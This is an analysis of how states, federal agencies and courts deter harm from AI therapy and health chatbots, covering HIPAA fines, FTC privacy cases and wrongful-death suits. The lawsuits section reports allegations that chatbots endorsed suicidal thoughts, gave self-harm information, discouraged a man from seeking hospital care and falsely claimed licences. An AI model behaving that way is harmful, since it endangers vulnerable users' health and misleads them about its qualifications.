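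Like the laws in Colorado and Tennessee, the order mainly restricts claims, and it does not stop DoNotPay from producing legal documents with AI. It also lets the company say that its product is as good as a lawyer if it can show this, an option Illinois does not give AI therapists.

Texas got a hospital AI company to make changes without requiring it to pay anything. Dallas-based Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). The state alleged that the company had misled hospitals by advertising an error rate below 1 in 100,000.

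A hospital would struggle to check a claim like that. Even if its staff reviewed 300,000 summaries and found no errors, they could only just be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. The result would also depend on what Pieces counted as an error. According to Mondaq's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles With Texas AG Over Product Safety*, the settlement addresses this by requiring the company to disclose in its marketing the known risks of error, and to explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them.

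Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and said the agreement was not a financial settlement. Pieces also said the attorney general's press release "misrepresents" the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company depends on hospitals' trust, so it had good reason to settle quickly even though it faced no fine. A free therapy app with anonymous users has much less reason to care what an attorney general says about it.

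In both cases, the public record shows what the companies agreed to do, but not whether their products became more accurate or whether other AI companies changed their advertising. Both cases also involved American companies with a known name and address, unlike the makers of many apps a state might want to stop.

### One counsellor and 5,000 users

A person who practises therapy without a licence can see only so many clients in a week. If the state orders her to stop, she has to give up the work or do it in secret, which makes it hard to find clients. If she carries on, Florida can jail her. An AI provider can serve 5,000 people as easily as 50, and the state cannot jail a company. The state could try to prosecute the founders under an older licensing law, but it would have to persuade a jury that writing software amounts to practising medicine or therapy, which would be difficult if a user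 had invented the AI character.

A person practising without a licence can also apply for one and continue lawfully. The woman in Washington who counselled patients without a licence had applications in progress when the state wrote to her. Having this option reduces what a person gains by breaking the law, since waiting for a licence may cost her only a year or two of income. Illinois has no licence for an AI therapist, so its maker has to leave the state, relabel the product or risk a penalty.

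Scale helps the state in one respect, because a single order against an app can protect many people. Florida needed 17 orders to stop 17 unlicensed therapists or businesses, who may have had a few hundred clients between them. One order against the example app would protect 5,000 users. If Illinois has the staff for only 20 AI cases a year, it could still reach most people who use therapy apps by pursuing the 20 most popular ones. Those users might then move to smaller apps, but the smaller apps would first have to attract them.

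### What a licensed clinician can lose

Clinicians who use forbidden AI risk professional discipline as well as fines. Illinois can fine a licensed psychologist up to $10,000 per violation and take action against her licence for, among other things, helping an unlicensed person pose as a psychologist, according to FindLaw. That rule might cover a clinician who lends her name to a chatbot, although a court would have to decide whether software counts as a "person".

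States do take licences away. In the year to June 2025, 381 complaints in Florida ended in revocation, 190 in voluntary surrender and 263 in suspension. Florida had almost 1.6 million licensed practitioners, so there was about one revocation or surrender for every 2,750. The state closed only one disciplinary case against a psychologist by final order that year, with a suspension, a fine and a reprimand. In Washington, 576 complaints about mental health counsellors over two years led to 33 disciplinary actions, including refused applications and orders against unlicensed people.

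The odds of punishment are therefore low for clinicians too. If certainty of punishment deters more than severity, as the research on crime suggests, the threat to their licences should not deter them much. But clinicians differ from most offenders. They have spent years earning the licence and must renew it regularly, and other states and hospitals can look up disciplinary actions in a federal database. Many would also follow the rule because it is part of their professional duty. Nobody has measured how much of their compliance comes from fear of the board.

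Some of this caution may reach AI providers through their customers. A company that sells an AI tool to clinics has to convince therapists that using it won't endanger their licences, so it may change the product even if it isn't worried about a $10,000 fine. A company that offers its chatbot directly to the public doesn't face this pressure.

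## What enforcement of health privacy law shows

American hospitals, clinics and health insurers have faced per-violation fines for mishandling patients' information for more than 20 years. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts how they use and share health information and requires them to keep it secure. Since 2013 the law has also applied to their "business associates", which are outside firms, such as software suppliers and accountants, that handle patients' information for them. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces the law and publishes the outcomes of the complaints it receives.

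### Four tiers and a yearly cap

Congress first allowed fines of $100 per violation, capped at $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement. In 2009 it raised the amounts and divided violations into four tiers by how culpable the violator is. The table gives the current per-violation amounts and published caps from HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). Verisk's *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026* reports that the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustments in April, so these amounts should stay in force for now.

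| Culpability | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation | Published yearly cap | Cap under the 2019 policy, before inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know and could not reasonably have known | $145 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $250,000 |
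| Wilful neglect, not corrected in time | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

There are two sets of caps because HHS changed its interpretation of the statute. For ten years it applied the highest cap to all four tiers, although critics complained that this made the statute's lower caps meaningless. HHS's *Notification of Enforcement Discretion Regarding HIPAA Civil Money Penalties* (2019) accepted that the critics' reading was better and lowered three of the four caps. HHS said it expected to rewrite the regulation too, but the amounts it published in January 2026 still had the old cap in every tier. Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026) asked HHS to resolve the inconsistency.

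If the lower caps have risen with inflation at the same rate as the published cap, they are now about $36,500, $146,000 and $365,000. In the lowest tier, the annual cap is half the maximum for a single violation, so a fine for one violation can never reach that maximum.

Suppose Illinois copied this scheme for AI therapy. If the department put the example app in the "reasonable cause" tier, the company would owe at most about $146,000 a year for breaking one requirement, no matter how many of the app's 5,000 users the department counted as separate violations. The company gains $420,000 a year from the app, so this fine would not deter it even if it were sure to pay. In the top tier, the cap would be $2.19 million, which would deter the company if it thought its chance of paying was above 19%. A company that knows about the ban and carries on would probably belong in the top tier. Tiers like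 these could therefore limit fines for honest mistakes and still deter companies from knowingly breaking the ban.

The cap applies separately to each requirement and each year, so violations of several requirements over several years can still add up to a large total. The health insurer Anthem paid $16 million in 2018 over a breach discovered in 2015, the largest federal HIPAA settlement so far, according to *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025). The cap was then $1.5 million, so HHS would have had to impose the maximum about 11 times to reach that sum, for example for violations of four requirements in each of three years. The breach exposed almost 79 million people's information, so the settlement came to about 20 cents per person.

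### How rarely the office asks for money

In 2024 the Office for Civil Rights received 30,256 complaints and resolved 28,228, including some from the year before. The table is based on HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*.

| What happened to complaints resolved in 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed at intake | 17,466 | 62% |
| Advice to the organisation, no investigation | 9,392 | 33% |
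| Investigated, not enough evidence of a violation | 704 | 2.5% |
| Investigated, advice given | 3 | 0.01% |
| Investigated, organisation had to make changes | 663 | 2.3% |
| Organisation also paid (included in the row above) | 9 | 0.03% |

About one complaint in 3,100 ended in a payment. That figure overstates the office's leniency, because many of the complaints it closed at intake were late or concerned companies that HIPAA does not cover. Without those, the share is still only about one in 1,200. The nine organisations paid $1,180,781 in total, an average of about $131,000.

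Data breaches are a better test because organisations must report them to HHS, so the office hardly has to look for them. HHS investigates every breach that affects 500 people or more. According to HIPAA Journal, the office resolved 785 breach investigations in 2024, and 12 of them (1.5%) ended in a payment. The organisations had usually done something wrong. The office closed 797 investigations that year that had not started with a complaint, nearly all of them about breaches, and 84% led to changes at the organisation.

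In the running example, the probability of a sanction is made up of four chances. The HIPAA record adds a fifth, the chance that an agency with a provable case asks for money at all. Suppose Illinois noticed and investigated every violation by the example app but sought a fine as rarely as the federal office does after a breach. It would then have to count about 2,750 violations to deter the app, compared with 350 in the running example.

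HHS would reply that it doesn't measure success in fines. *Enforcement Data* explains that HHS settles for a percentage of the possible penalty and makes the organisation spend money on fixing the underlying problem, often under monitoring. This makes sense for a hospital, which can fix its security and keep treating patients. An app that Illinois bans has nothing comparable to fix, so the state could only tell its maker to stop offering it, which adds little deterrence without a fine.

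The office is also slow. It began investigating Heritage Valley Health System, a Pennsylvania hospital group, in October 2017 after press reports of a security incident, and settled for $950,000 in February 2024. Cascade Eye and Skin Centers in Washington State agreed in 2024 to pay $250,000 over a ransomware attack reported in May 2017. Unlike a hospital, a start-up may well have closed after seven years. If its founders want a 20% annual return, a $10,000 fine due in seven years is equivalent to a fine of about $2,800 today.

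Congress told HHS to audit organisations periodically, which would find problems before a breach exposes them. HHS started no audits in 2024 because it lacked the money. This is discouraging for the AI laws because repeated inspection has a better record against corporate offending than punishment does. A federal department with a legal duty to inspect is also better equipped to do so than a state licensing agency that waits for complaints.

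The yearly totals depend heavily on a few cases. In 2018 the office announced a record total of nearly $28.7 million, according to National Law Review's *HHS Immediately Reduces Annual Limits Across HIPAA Violations*. Anthem accounted for $16 million of that, and another $4.3 million came from a penalty that a court later threw out. The remaining $8.4 million or so is less than the $9.9 million total for 2024.

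Enforcement since then has come in bursts. The office announced 16 settlements between January and August 2025 with organisations that had not properly assessed the risks to their data, then none for six months, according to McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions*. In April, HHS (2026) announced four settlements over ransomware attacks that affected more than 427,000 people. The settlements totalled $1,165,000 (Lopez, *OCR Imposes $1,165,000 in HIPAA Penalties on Four Covered Entities*), or less than $3 per person affected.

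### The MD Anderson ruling

The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center lost three unencrypted devices in 2012 and 2013. A thief took a faculty member's laptop, a trainee lost a USB drive on her way home, and a visiting researcher lost another. Together the devices held information on almost 35,000 people. The hospital reported the losses itself, and HHS fined it $4,348,000.

Two levels of appeal inside HHS upheld the fine. The hospital then became the first organisation to take a HIPAA fine to a federal appeals court, according to JD Supra, and in January 2021 the court threw the whole penalty out. Judge Oldham (2021), in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*, gave four reasons:

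- The regulation required "a mechanism" for encryption. The hospital had one, since it gave staff encryption devices and trained them to use them. That three people had not done so did not mean the mechanism was missing.
- The ban on disclosure covered giving information to someone outside the organisation. HHS could not show that anyone outside had received it.
- HHS had treated similar cases differently. A burglar took an unencrypted laptop from an employee of Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, with information on more than 33,000 patients, and HHS imposed no penalty. It never explained the difference.
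- HHS had put the violations in the "reasonable cause" tier, where Congress had set a yearly cap of $100,000 for each requirement. It had charged $1.5 million a year for the disclosures.

HHS had already given up most of the fine before the court ruled, conceding after the hospital sued that it could not defend more than $450,000. It had lowered its yearly caps on fines in April 2019, more than a year and a half before the ruling, so the ruling did not cause that change, though the hospital's challenge may have contributed to it. The ruling is binding only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

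The first two reasons should worry a state that wants to enforce a loosely worded AI law. HHS lost over the ordinary meaning of "mechanism" and "disclosure" even though it had written the regulation itself. Illinois has no regulation that settles whether a general-purpose chatbot "offers" therapy or whether a breathing exercise "improves" mental health, and it will have to argue both points.

Companies fined over unapproved AI could also make the Cedars-Sinai comparison. An agency with few investigators has to pick its targets, and the first company it fines will point to similar apps that the agency left alone. Not all state courts review penalties as the federal court did, but a department would be wise to record why it chose that app before it issues the fine. It could choose the most popular app, or the one with the most explicit claims, and state that reason.

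### Patients' access to their records

HIPAA also gives patients a right to copies of their own records, normally within 30 days. In 2019 the office began a campaign against organisations that ignored such requests. In December 2025 it announced its 54th case, a $112,500 settlement with the occupational health company Concentra (Mondaq, *Health Company Pays $112,500 to Settle HIPAA Right to Access Enforcement Action*). The patient had asked six times and waited more than a year.

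Other cases are similar. A New Jersey nursing home paid $100,000 after a man asked for his mother's records in April 2020 and did not receive them until December, although he had sent proof of his authority the day after the home requested it. Rio Hondo Community Mental Health Center in California took nearly seven months to give a patient access to records and faced a $100,000 penalty. American Medical Response, an ambulance company, took more than a year and owed $115,200.

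These penalties are closer to what the AI laws provide than Anthem's $16 million is, and they are more likely to deter than their rarity suggests. The office has brought about nine such cases a year, and it resolved 541 complaints about access in 2024, so perhaps one complaint in 60 leads to a penalty. At $100,000 per penalty, an ignored request that ends in a complaint costs the organisation about $1,700 on average. Copying a file usually costs far less. A rarely imposed fine can still deter when obeying the law is this cheap, as it is for an app that only has to delete a false licence number.

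The violation is also easy to prove, since the office needs little more than the dates of the request and the reply. The victim knows about the violation, is annoyed and wants something, and so has reasons to complain that a satisfied user of an AI therapist does not.

The number of penalties can't show whether more patients now get their records on time, and Florida's orders can't show whether fewer people practise without a licence. A good test would have patients at a random sample of clinics request their records each year and note how long they wait. The same approach would work for AI therapy, with testers asking a random sample of chatbots whether they hold a licence.

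### Whether enforcement reduced breaches

Organisations reported 18 breaches in 2009 and 707 in 2022, according to *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches*. This rise is very weak evidence that deterrence failed. The duty to report began only in late September 2009, and since then hospitals have moved more of their records onto computers and criminals have started using ransomware. Breaches might have risen even faster without HIPAA.

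A study by Niam Yaraghi and Ram Gopal avoids this problem by using the 2013 change that made business associates liable, as hospitals, clinics and insurers already were. In Brookings' *Profiles in patient privacy protection* (2017), the researchers compare the change to a clinical trial, with business associates as the treatment group and the organisations already liable as the control group. More hacking or better record-keeping should affect both groups, so if breaches fell among business associates relative to the others, the new liability is a plausible cause. Yaraghi reports a significant reduction, equal to 165 breaches prevented.

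This is the most encouraging result for those who hope that fines will change behaviour, and it concerns companies that, like AI providers, had just become liable. It also came despite an opposing trend. Ignatovski (2026) notes in *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* that health care organisations have come to rely more on business associates.

But the study has weaknesses. The two groups may have faced different kinds of attack, in which case their breaches would have diverged anyway. Its data include only breaches that organisations reported. And business associates became subject to security standards and penalties at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the fines. Some of it probably came from pressure by hospitals, which had their own reasons to demand better security from suppliers. Companies that sell apps directly to the public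 don't face that pressure.

A later study of the same change found no effect. *Patient Health Record Protection Beyond the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* used 5,140 breaches to compare states that have stricter privacy laws than HIPAA with states that rely on HIPAA alone. After the change, the number of people affected per breach rose about 9% more in the stricter states, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .50). This comparison detects only a change in the gap between the two groups, so it would miss an improvement in security that was equal everywhere. The study also measured the size of breaches, not their number, so the new rule could have prevented 165 breaches without changing the result.

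Neither study tested the effect of a fine's size. The 2019 decision would allow such a test, since it cut the yearly cap for a "reasonable cause" violation by 93% and left the cap for uncorrected wilful neglect unchanged. But researchers would struggle to use it, because they rarely know which tier a hospital would have fallen into, and the pandemic began less than a year later.

### Therapy apps and the Federal Trade Commission

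Most mental health apps fall outside HIPAA because no clinic, hospital or insurer runs them. If a company shares what users enter in such an app, the main federal threat it faces is an FTC case for deceiving customers. The FTC brought three prominent cases over health data in 2023 and 2024.

GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2023. The FTC alleged that it had shared information about users' medicines and health conditions with Facebook, Google and other advertising companies. The penalty was about 0.2% of GoodRx's 2022 revenue of about $767 million.

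BetterHelp, which matches users with licensed therapists online, agreed that year to pay $7.8 million for sharing mental health data with Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest after promising to keep it confidential (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *What's On Your Mind?*). The payment, which went to customer refunds, was less than 1% of the company's 2022 revenue of about $1 billion.

The telehealth company Cerebral agreed to a $10 million penalty in a 2024 settlement, but the FTC let it pay only $2 million because it could not afford the rest. It also had to pay about $5 million in refunds. Companies that can't pay their penalties aren't always tiny, since Cerebral had handled the data of more than 3 million people.

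The three orders also bar GoodRx and BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising, and Cerebral from using it for most advertising. For a company that finds its customers through targeted advertisements, such a restriction probably costs more than the payment, and its effect lasts much longer. The Illinois act has no equivalent restriction for an app that relabels itself and remains available.

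Three years after the BetterHelp case, Georgiou and colleagues studied how 25 Android apps for mental health and life coaching handle users' data. Each app had at least 10,000 downloads, and the sample included Ash, Replika, Wysa and Talkie. In July and August 2026, the researchers examined each app's code for trackers, software that sends information to outside companies, and monitored which companies 20 of the apps contacted during use. They then compared their findings with the apps' privacy policies.

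| Finding | Apps |
|---|---|
| At least one tracker that the privacy policy does not name | 24 of 25 |
| Half or more of the trackers not named | 18 of 20 |
| Contacted at least one advertising or marketing service | 14 of 20 |
| Asked mental health questions before the user had an account | 9 of 20 |
| Policy says that outside AI companies process users' data | 14 of 25 |
| Policy names those AI companies | 5 of 25 |

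Talkie contained 21 trackers, none of which were listed in its policy. Wysa, Youper, Happify and Aura showed new users statements that what they entered was private or confidential, but all four contained trackers that their policies did not list. The coaching app Rocky sent the text of each of its messages to an Amazon text-to-speech service, and its policy did not mention Amazon.

These results are less damning than they look. The researchers could mostly see which companies an app contacted but not what it sent them, and some trackers only report crashes. Developers may also have copied in other companies' software without checking what it did. We also can't conclude that the FTC's cases failed, because the researchers have no comparable figures from before 2023, when apps may have been worse. But even after a $7.8 million settlement in the same industry, most of these companies did not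 have an accurate privacy policy, which is one of the least expensive parts of compliance.

Replika is a closer test because Italy's data protection authority had already fined its developer €5 million in April 2025, partly for inadequate privacy notices. More than a year later, Replika's policy named none of the trackers that Georgiou and colleagues found in the app. They studied the American version, and the company may have fixed other faults that the Italian authority cared about more. Still, a fine 500 times the Illinois maximum did not lead the company to publish a complete privacy policy everywhere it operates.

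A letter got rather better results in one case. On November 15, 2026, the researchers told all 25 developers what they had found, and three had replied by November 19. Hapday had already rewritten its policy to name its marketing services and AI suppliers, Limbic promised to remove a microphone permission that it said it did not use, and Noah said it had asked its developers to correct its policy and permissions. Nobody had threatened to fine them. But Hapday changed its description of what it does with data and apparently not its practices, which is the same easy response that the AI therapy bans tend to produce.

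### Lawsuits over hospital websites

Hospitals have used the same trackers on their websites, where a visitor may search for an oncologist or book an appointment. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so their lawyers rely on state privacy laws, including old wiretapping laws. A federal judge in Pennsylvania recently let most of a lawsuit against Warren General Hospital proceed over allegations that it passed visitors' health information to Meta and others, according to Law360's *Pa. Hospital Must Face Bulk Of Website Pixel Tracking Row*. The judge allowed the wiretap claim and six others.

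Settlements with patients and users can be much larger than regulators' penalties. Advocate Aurora Health, a hospital group in Illinois and Wisconsin, agreed to pay $12.2 million to settle claims on behalf of about 2.5 million patients. That is more than the Office for Civil Rights collected nationwide in 2024. GoodRx, which had paid the FTC $1.5 million, later agreed to pay users $25 million over the same practices.

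Each patient gets little from such a settlement, about $5 in Advocate Aurora's case before the lawyers take their share, but the claims can add up to a large sum for the hospital. Pennsylvania's wiretap law, for example, lets a successful plaintiff recover at least $1,000 without proving any loss, so a class of 10,000 website visitors could claim $10 million. This works like a flat fine per person, and the lawyers who bring the case have a strong incentive to include as many people as they can. They can also find violations easily, since anyone who opens the website can see which companies it contacts.

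The settlements do not prove that hospitals have removed the trackers, and a hospital may settle a weak claim because losing would be ruinous. Smaller hospitals might also drop harmless tools that show which pages patients can't find. But private lawyers don't need a legislature to fund them, and they always seek money. Among the AI therapy laws, Vermont's, Maine's and Tennessee's may permit private suits.

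## Liability to the people harmed

A person injured by an AI therapist can also sue the company behind it. Damages would depend on how badly the person was hurt, so a single death can cost a company millions of dollars, while the maximum fine in Illinois is $10,000 per violation. But the company pays damages only after the harm has happened, and only if someone sues and proves that the chatbot caused it.

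### Shavell's four tests

Lawsuits and regulation can both make companies take care. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when a company knows more than the regulator about its product's dangers and the cost of reducing them, because liability leaves the company to choose the precautions. An AI provider has its users' conversations and can test a change before releasing it, while a licensing agency that relies on complaints sees very little. This favours liability, but a company that fears lawsuits may avoid studying the harm it does, because a plaintiff's lawyers could demand the results.

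Liability deters small companies less when they cannot pay for the harm they cause. A start-up with $1 million cannot pay $5 million for a death, so it has too little reason to prevent one. OpenAI could pay many such claims, and most clinicians carry insurance. Character.AI's bankruptcy is a warning, because the buyer of a bankrupt company's assets often takes them free of old claims. Injured users may then have to share the proceeds of the sale with other creditors.

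Many injured people never sue. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. A user whose depression lasted six months longer because an app put her off seeing a doctor may not realise it harmed her. Families who lose someone are more likely to sue, and they have better evidence against a chatbot than they would against most therapists, because the user's phone may still hold every conversation.

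Enforcement through lawsuits costs nothing until somebody is hurt, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. This advantage matters less for the AI therapy bans, since Illinois also waits for complaints. Once a case starts, a lawsuit over a death is likely to cost far more than a licensing hearing.

Shavell thought that activities posing serious hazards to health generally needed direct regulation. Shavell later found, in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape a suit or be unable to pay. For AI in care, this suggests relying on lawsuits mainly for serious injuries caused by large companies, and on regulators for small companies and for harm spread thinly across many people.

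### Negligence, defects and misleading claims

The Illinois act gives injured people no right to sue over a breach, but they can still sue under ordinary injury law. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of care, was careless, and caused her injury. Many courts treat the breach of a safety law as proof of carelessness, or at least as evidence of it. Lawyers call the stronger version negligence per se. Four of the eight cases discussed in a motion to coordinate the lawsuits against OpenAI relied on it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

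A breach of a licensing law may be less useful to an injured person. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence was not evidence that he had treated a patient carelessly, because having one would not have changed the treatment. New York's legislature later reversed that rule, but a chatbot company outside New York could try the same argument.

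Laws on AI companions may help plaintiffs more, because they describe precautions. Twelve states have passed such laws, and all twelve require a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Nine of the laws take effect in 2027. After that, a company without a protocol will find it hard to convince a jury in those states that it was careful.

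Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the company was careless. These rules cover products, not services or ideas, so defendants have good reason to argue that a chatbot is not a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) adds that product liability cases can bring punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

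Consumer protection law covers misleading claims, such as a false claim to hold a medical licence. It suits users who paid for something they did not get, but some of these laws require a loss of money or property, which users of a free chatbot may not be able to show. A patient can also sue a clinician for malpractice if the clinician used an AI tool carelessly.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

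In the best-known chatbot lawsuit, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Tech Policy Press.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported. Under that distinction, defects could include a missing age check but not a character's opinion about death. A chatbot's false claim to be a psychiatrist is hard to classify, because the harm comes through words that a better design would have blocked.

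Conway also said she was not ready to hold that a language model's output is speech, which the First Amendment would protect. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free speech organisation FIRE calls her analysis cursory and says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. An appeal court might have agreed with FIRE, but a defendant usually cannot appeal such a ruling straight away, and the case ended before it reached one.

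In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy reported for CNN that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

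The families avoided a trial, but the settlement gave other companies little indication of how much they might have to pay for a death. Conway's ruling also does not bind other courts. She was deciding whether the claims could proceed, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

In late 2025, while the suits were pending, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. That is a much bigger change than a new label, but it can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone because regulators and legislators were also pressing the company at the time.

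### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the coordinated cases

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported their claim that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology to block conversations about self-harm. If a jury accepts this claim, it would have strong evidence of carelessness, because OpenAI already had the technology to block those conversations. The family also argues that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

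On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about the safeguards it hoped to improve. It had almost certainly planned some of the improvements earlier, but the timing suggests that the company cared how the case would look.

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine's. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases in the coordination motion concern deaths. The people who died were between 16 and 48 years old, so rules that protect only children would not have covered most of them.

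The official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. The latest reported steps are procedural. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits on October 14 and expect them to join the others, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

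The plaintiffs may not need to win on product liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court would not extend product liability to the companies. Chatbot companies could also be found negligent.

In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it could not have foreseen harm is weaker when users repeatedly tell the chatbot that they want to die.

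### The pastor's lawsuit over medical advice

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on July 22, 2026. He says he had symptoms of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else. His lawyers say in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that ChatGPT coached him against going to hospital and appealed to his religious identity. Doctors eventually found clots in both lungs. He survived but lost his job and home.

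Winters brings eight claims against OpenAI, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer protection and privacy laws. He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, an accusation Pennsylvania makes against Character.AI. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

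The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* repeats a description of the suit against OpenAI as the first known case to argue that a general-purpose chatbot should be liable for bad medical advice. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as medical advice, because a family had already sued OpenAI in May over a fatal overdose, alleging that ChatGPT gave their son false information about drugs (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). In another 2026 case, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

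Cause may be easier to prove in these cases than in a suicide case. A doctor can testify about what happens when someone stops a seizure medicine too quickly, and the transcript would show whether the patient followed the chatbot's schedule. The company can still argue that the patient should have asked a doctor. California courts reduce damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault, so if a jury valued Winters's losses at $2 million and held him 40% responsible, he would receive $1.2 million.

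Besides damages, Winters has asked for a halt to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's dedicated health product, until independent auditors consider it safe. The halt could cost OpenAI far more than the damages.

### When damages exceed a fine

Suppose that the example app seriously injures one in 10,000 users each year, and that the damages for each injury are $2 million. With 5,000 users, the app causes one such injury every two years on average. If the company has to pay those damages once, it costs them as much as 200 maximum fines in Illinois.

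But it may not have to pay. The table assumes that 20% of serious injuries lead to a full award, and compares a company that can pay the award with a start-up that has $1 million.

| | Company that can pay in full | Start-up with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages per year | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected yearly saving from a safeguard that prevents half the injuries | $100,000 | $50,000 |
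| Chance of payment at which the company would withdraw the app | 42% | 84% |

Neither company withdraws, because the app's yearly gain from breaking the law is $420,000. But if the safeguard cost $60,000 a year, the richer company would buy it. A ban on offering therapy gives a company that has decided not to withdraw much less reason to buy the safeguard, because the app would still be illegal with it. The Illinois department may, however, set a lower fine if the app does less harm.

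Liability fits Utah's conditional approach better than Illinois's ban because it encourages companies to make the product safer and drives them out of the market only if the harm they must pay for exceeds their profit.

Suppose the app also causes small injuries, such as a few weeks of worse sleep or a delayed appointment, that cost each of its 5,000 users $200 a year. The total is $1 million a year, as much as the harm from the serious injuries. No lawyer would take a $200 case, so the company would probably pay nothing. A regulator that counted violations by user could address all of this harm in a single case.

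Even serious injuries may go uncompensated if nobody can tell which ones the app caused. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 100 users go to hospital in a crisis, and 30 of them would have stayed well without the app. If the 100 cases look alike, the chance that the app caused any given crisis is 30%, so every claim should fail. If the app had caused 60 of the crises, every claim should succeed, and the company would also pay for the 40 it did not cause. Transcripts help to distinguish the cases. A family can use them to show what the chatbot said in the last hour before the crisis, but not what would have happened without it.

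### Statutory damages

A legislature can make small claims worth bringing by setting a minimum award, known as statutory damages. California did this in SB 243, its 2025 law on companion chatbots. According to The National Law Review, an injured person can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The law is in force, although its annual reporting duty doesn't start until July 2027.

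The table compares what individuals can recover under several chatbot laws. The Tennessee, Vermont and Maine laws rely on those states' general consumer protection acts.

| Law | Can individuals sue? | What they can recover |
|---|---|---|
| California, companion chatbots | Yes, if injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
| Tennessee, AI therapy claims | Yes, for lost money or property | Actual damages, up to tripled for wilful violations |
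| Vermont, AI therapy | Yes | Damages or the price paid, legal fees, and up to three times the price as punishment |
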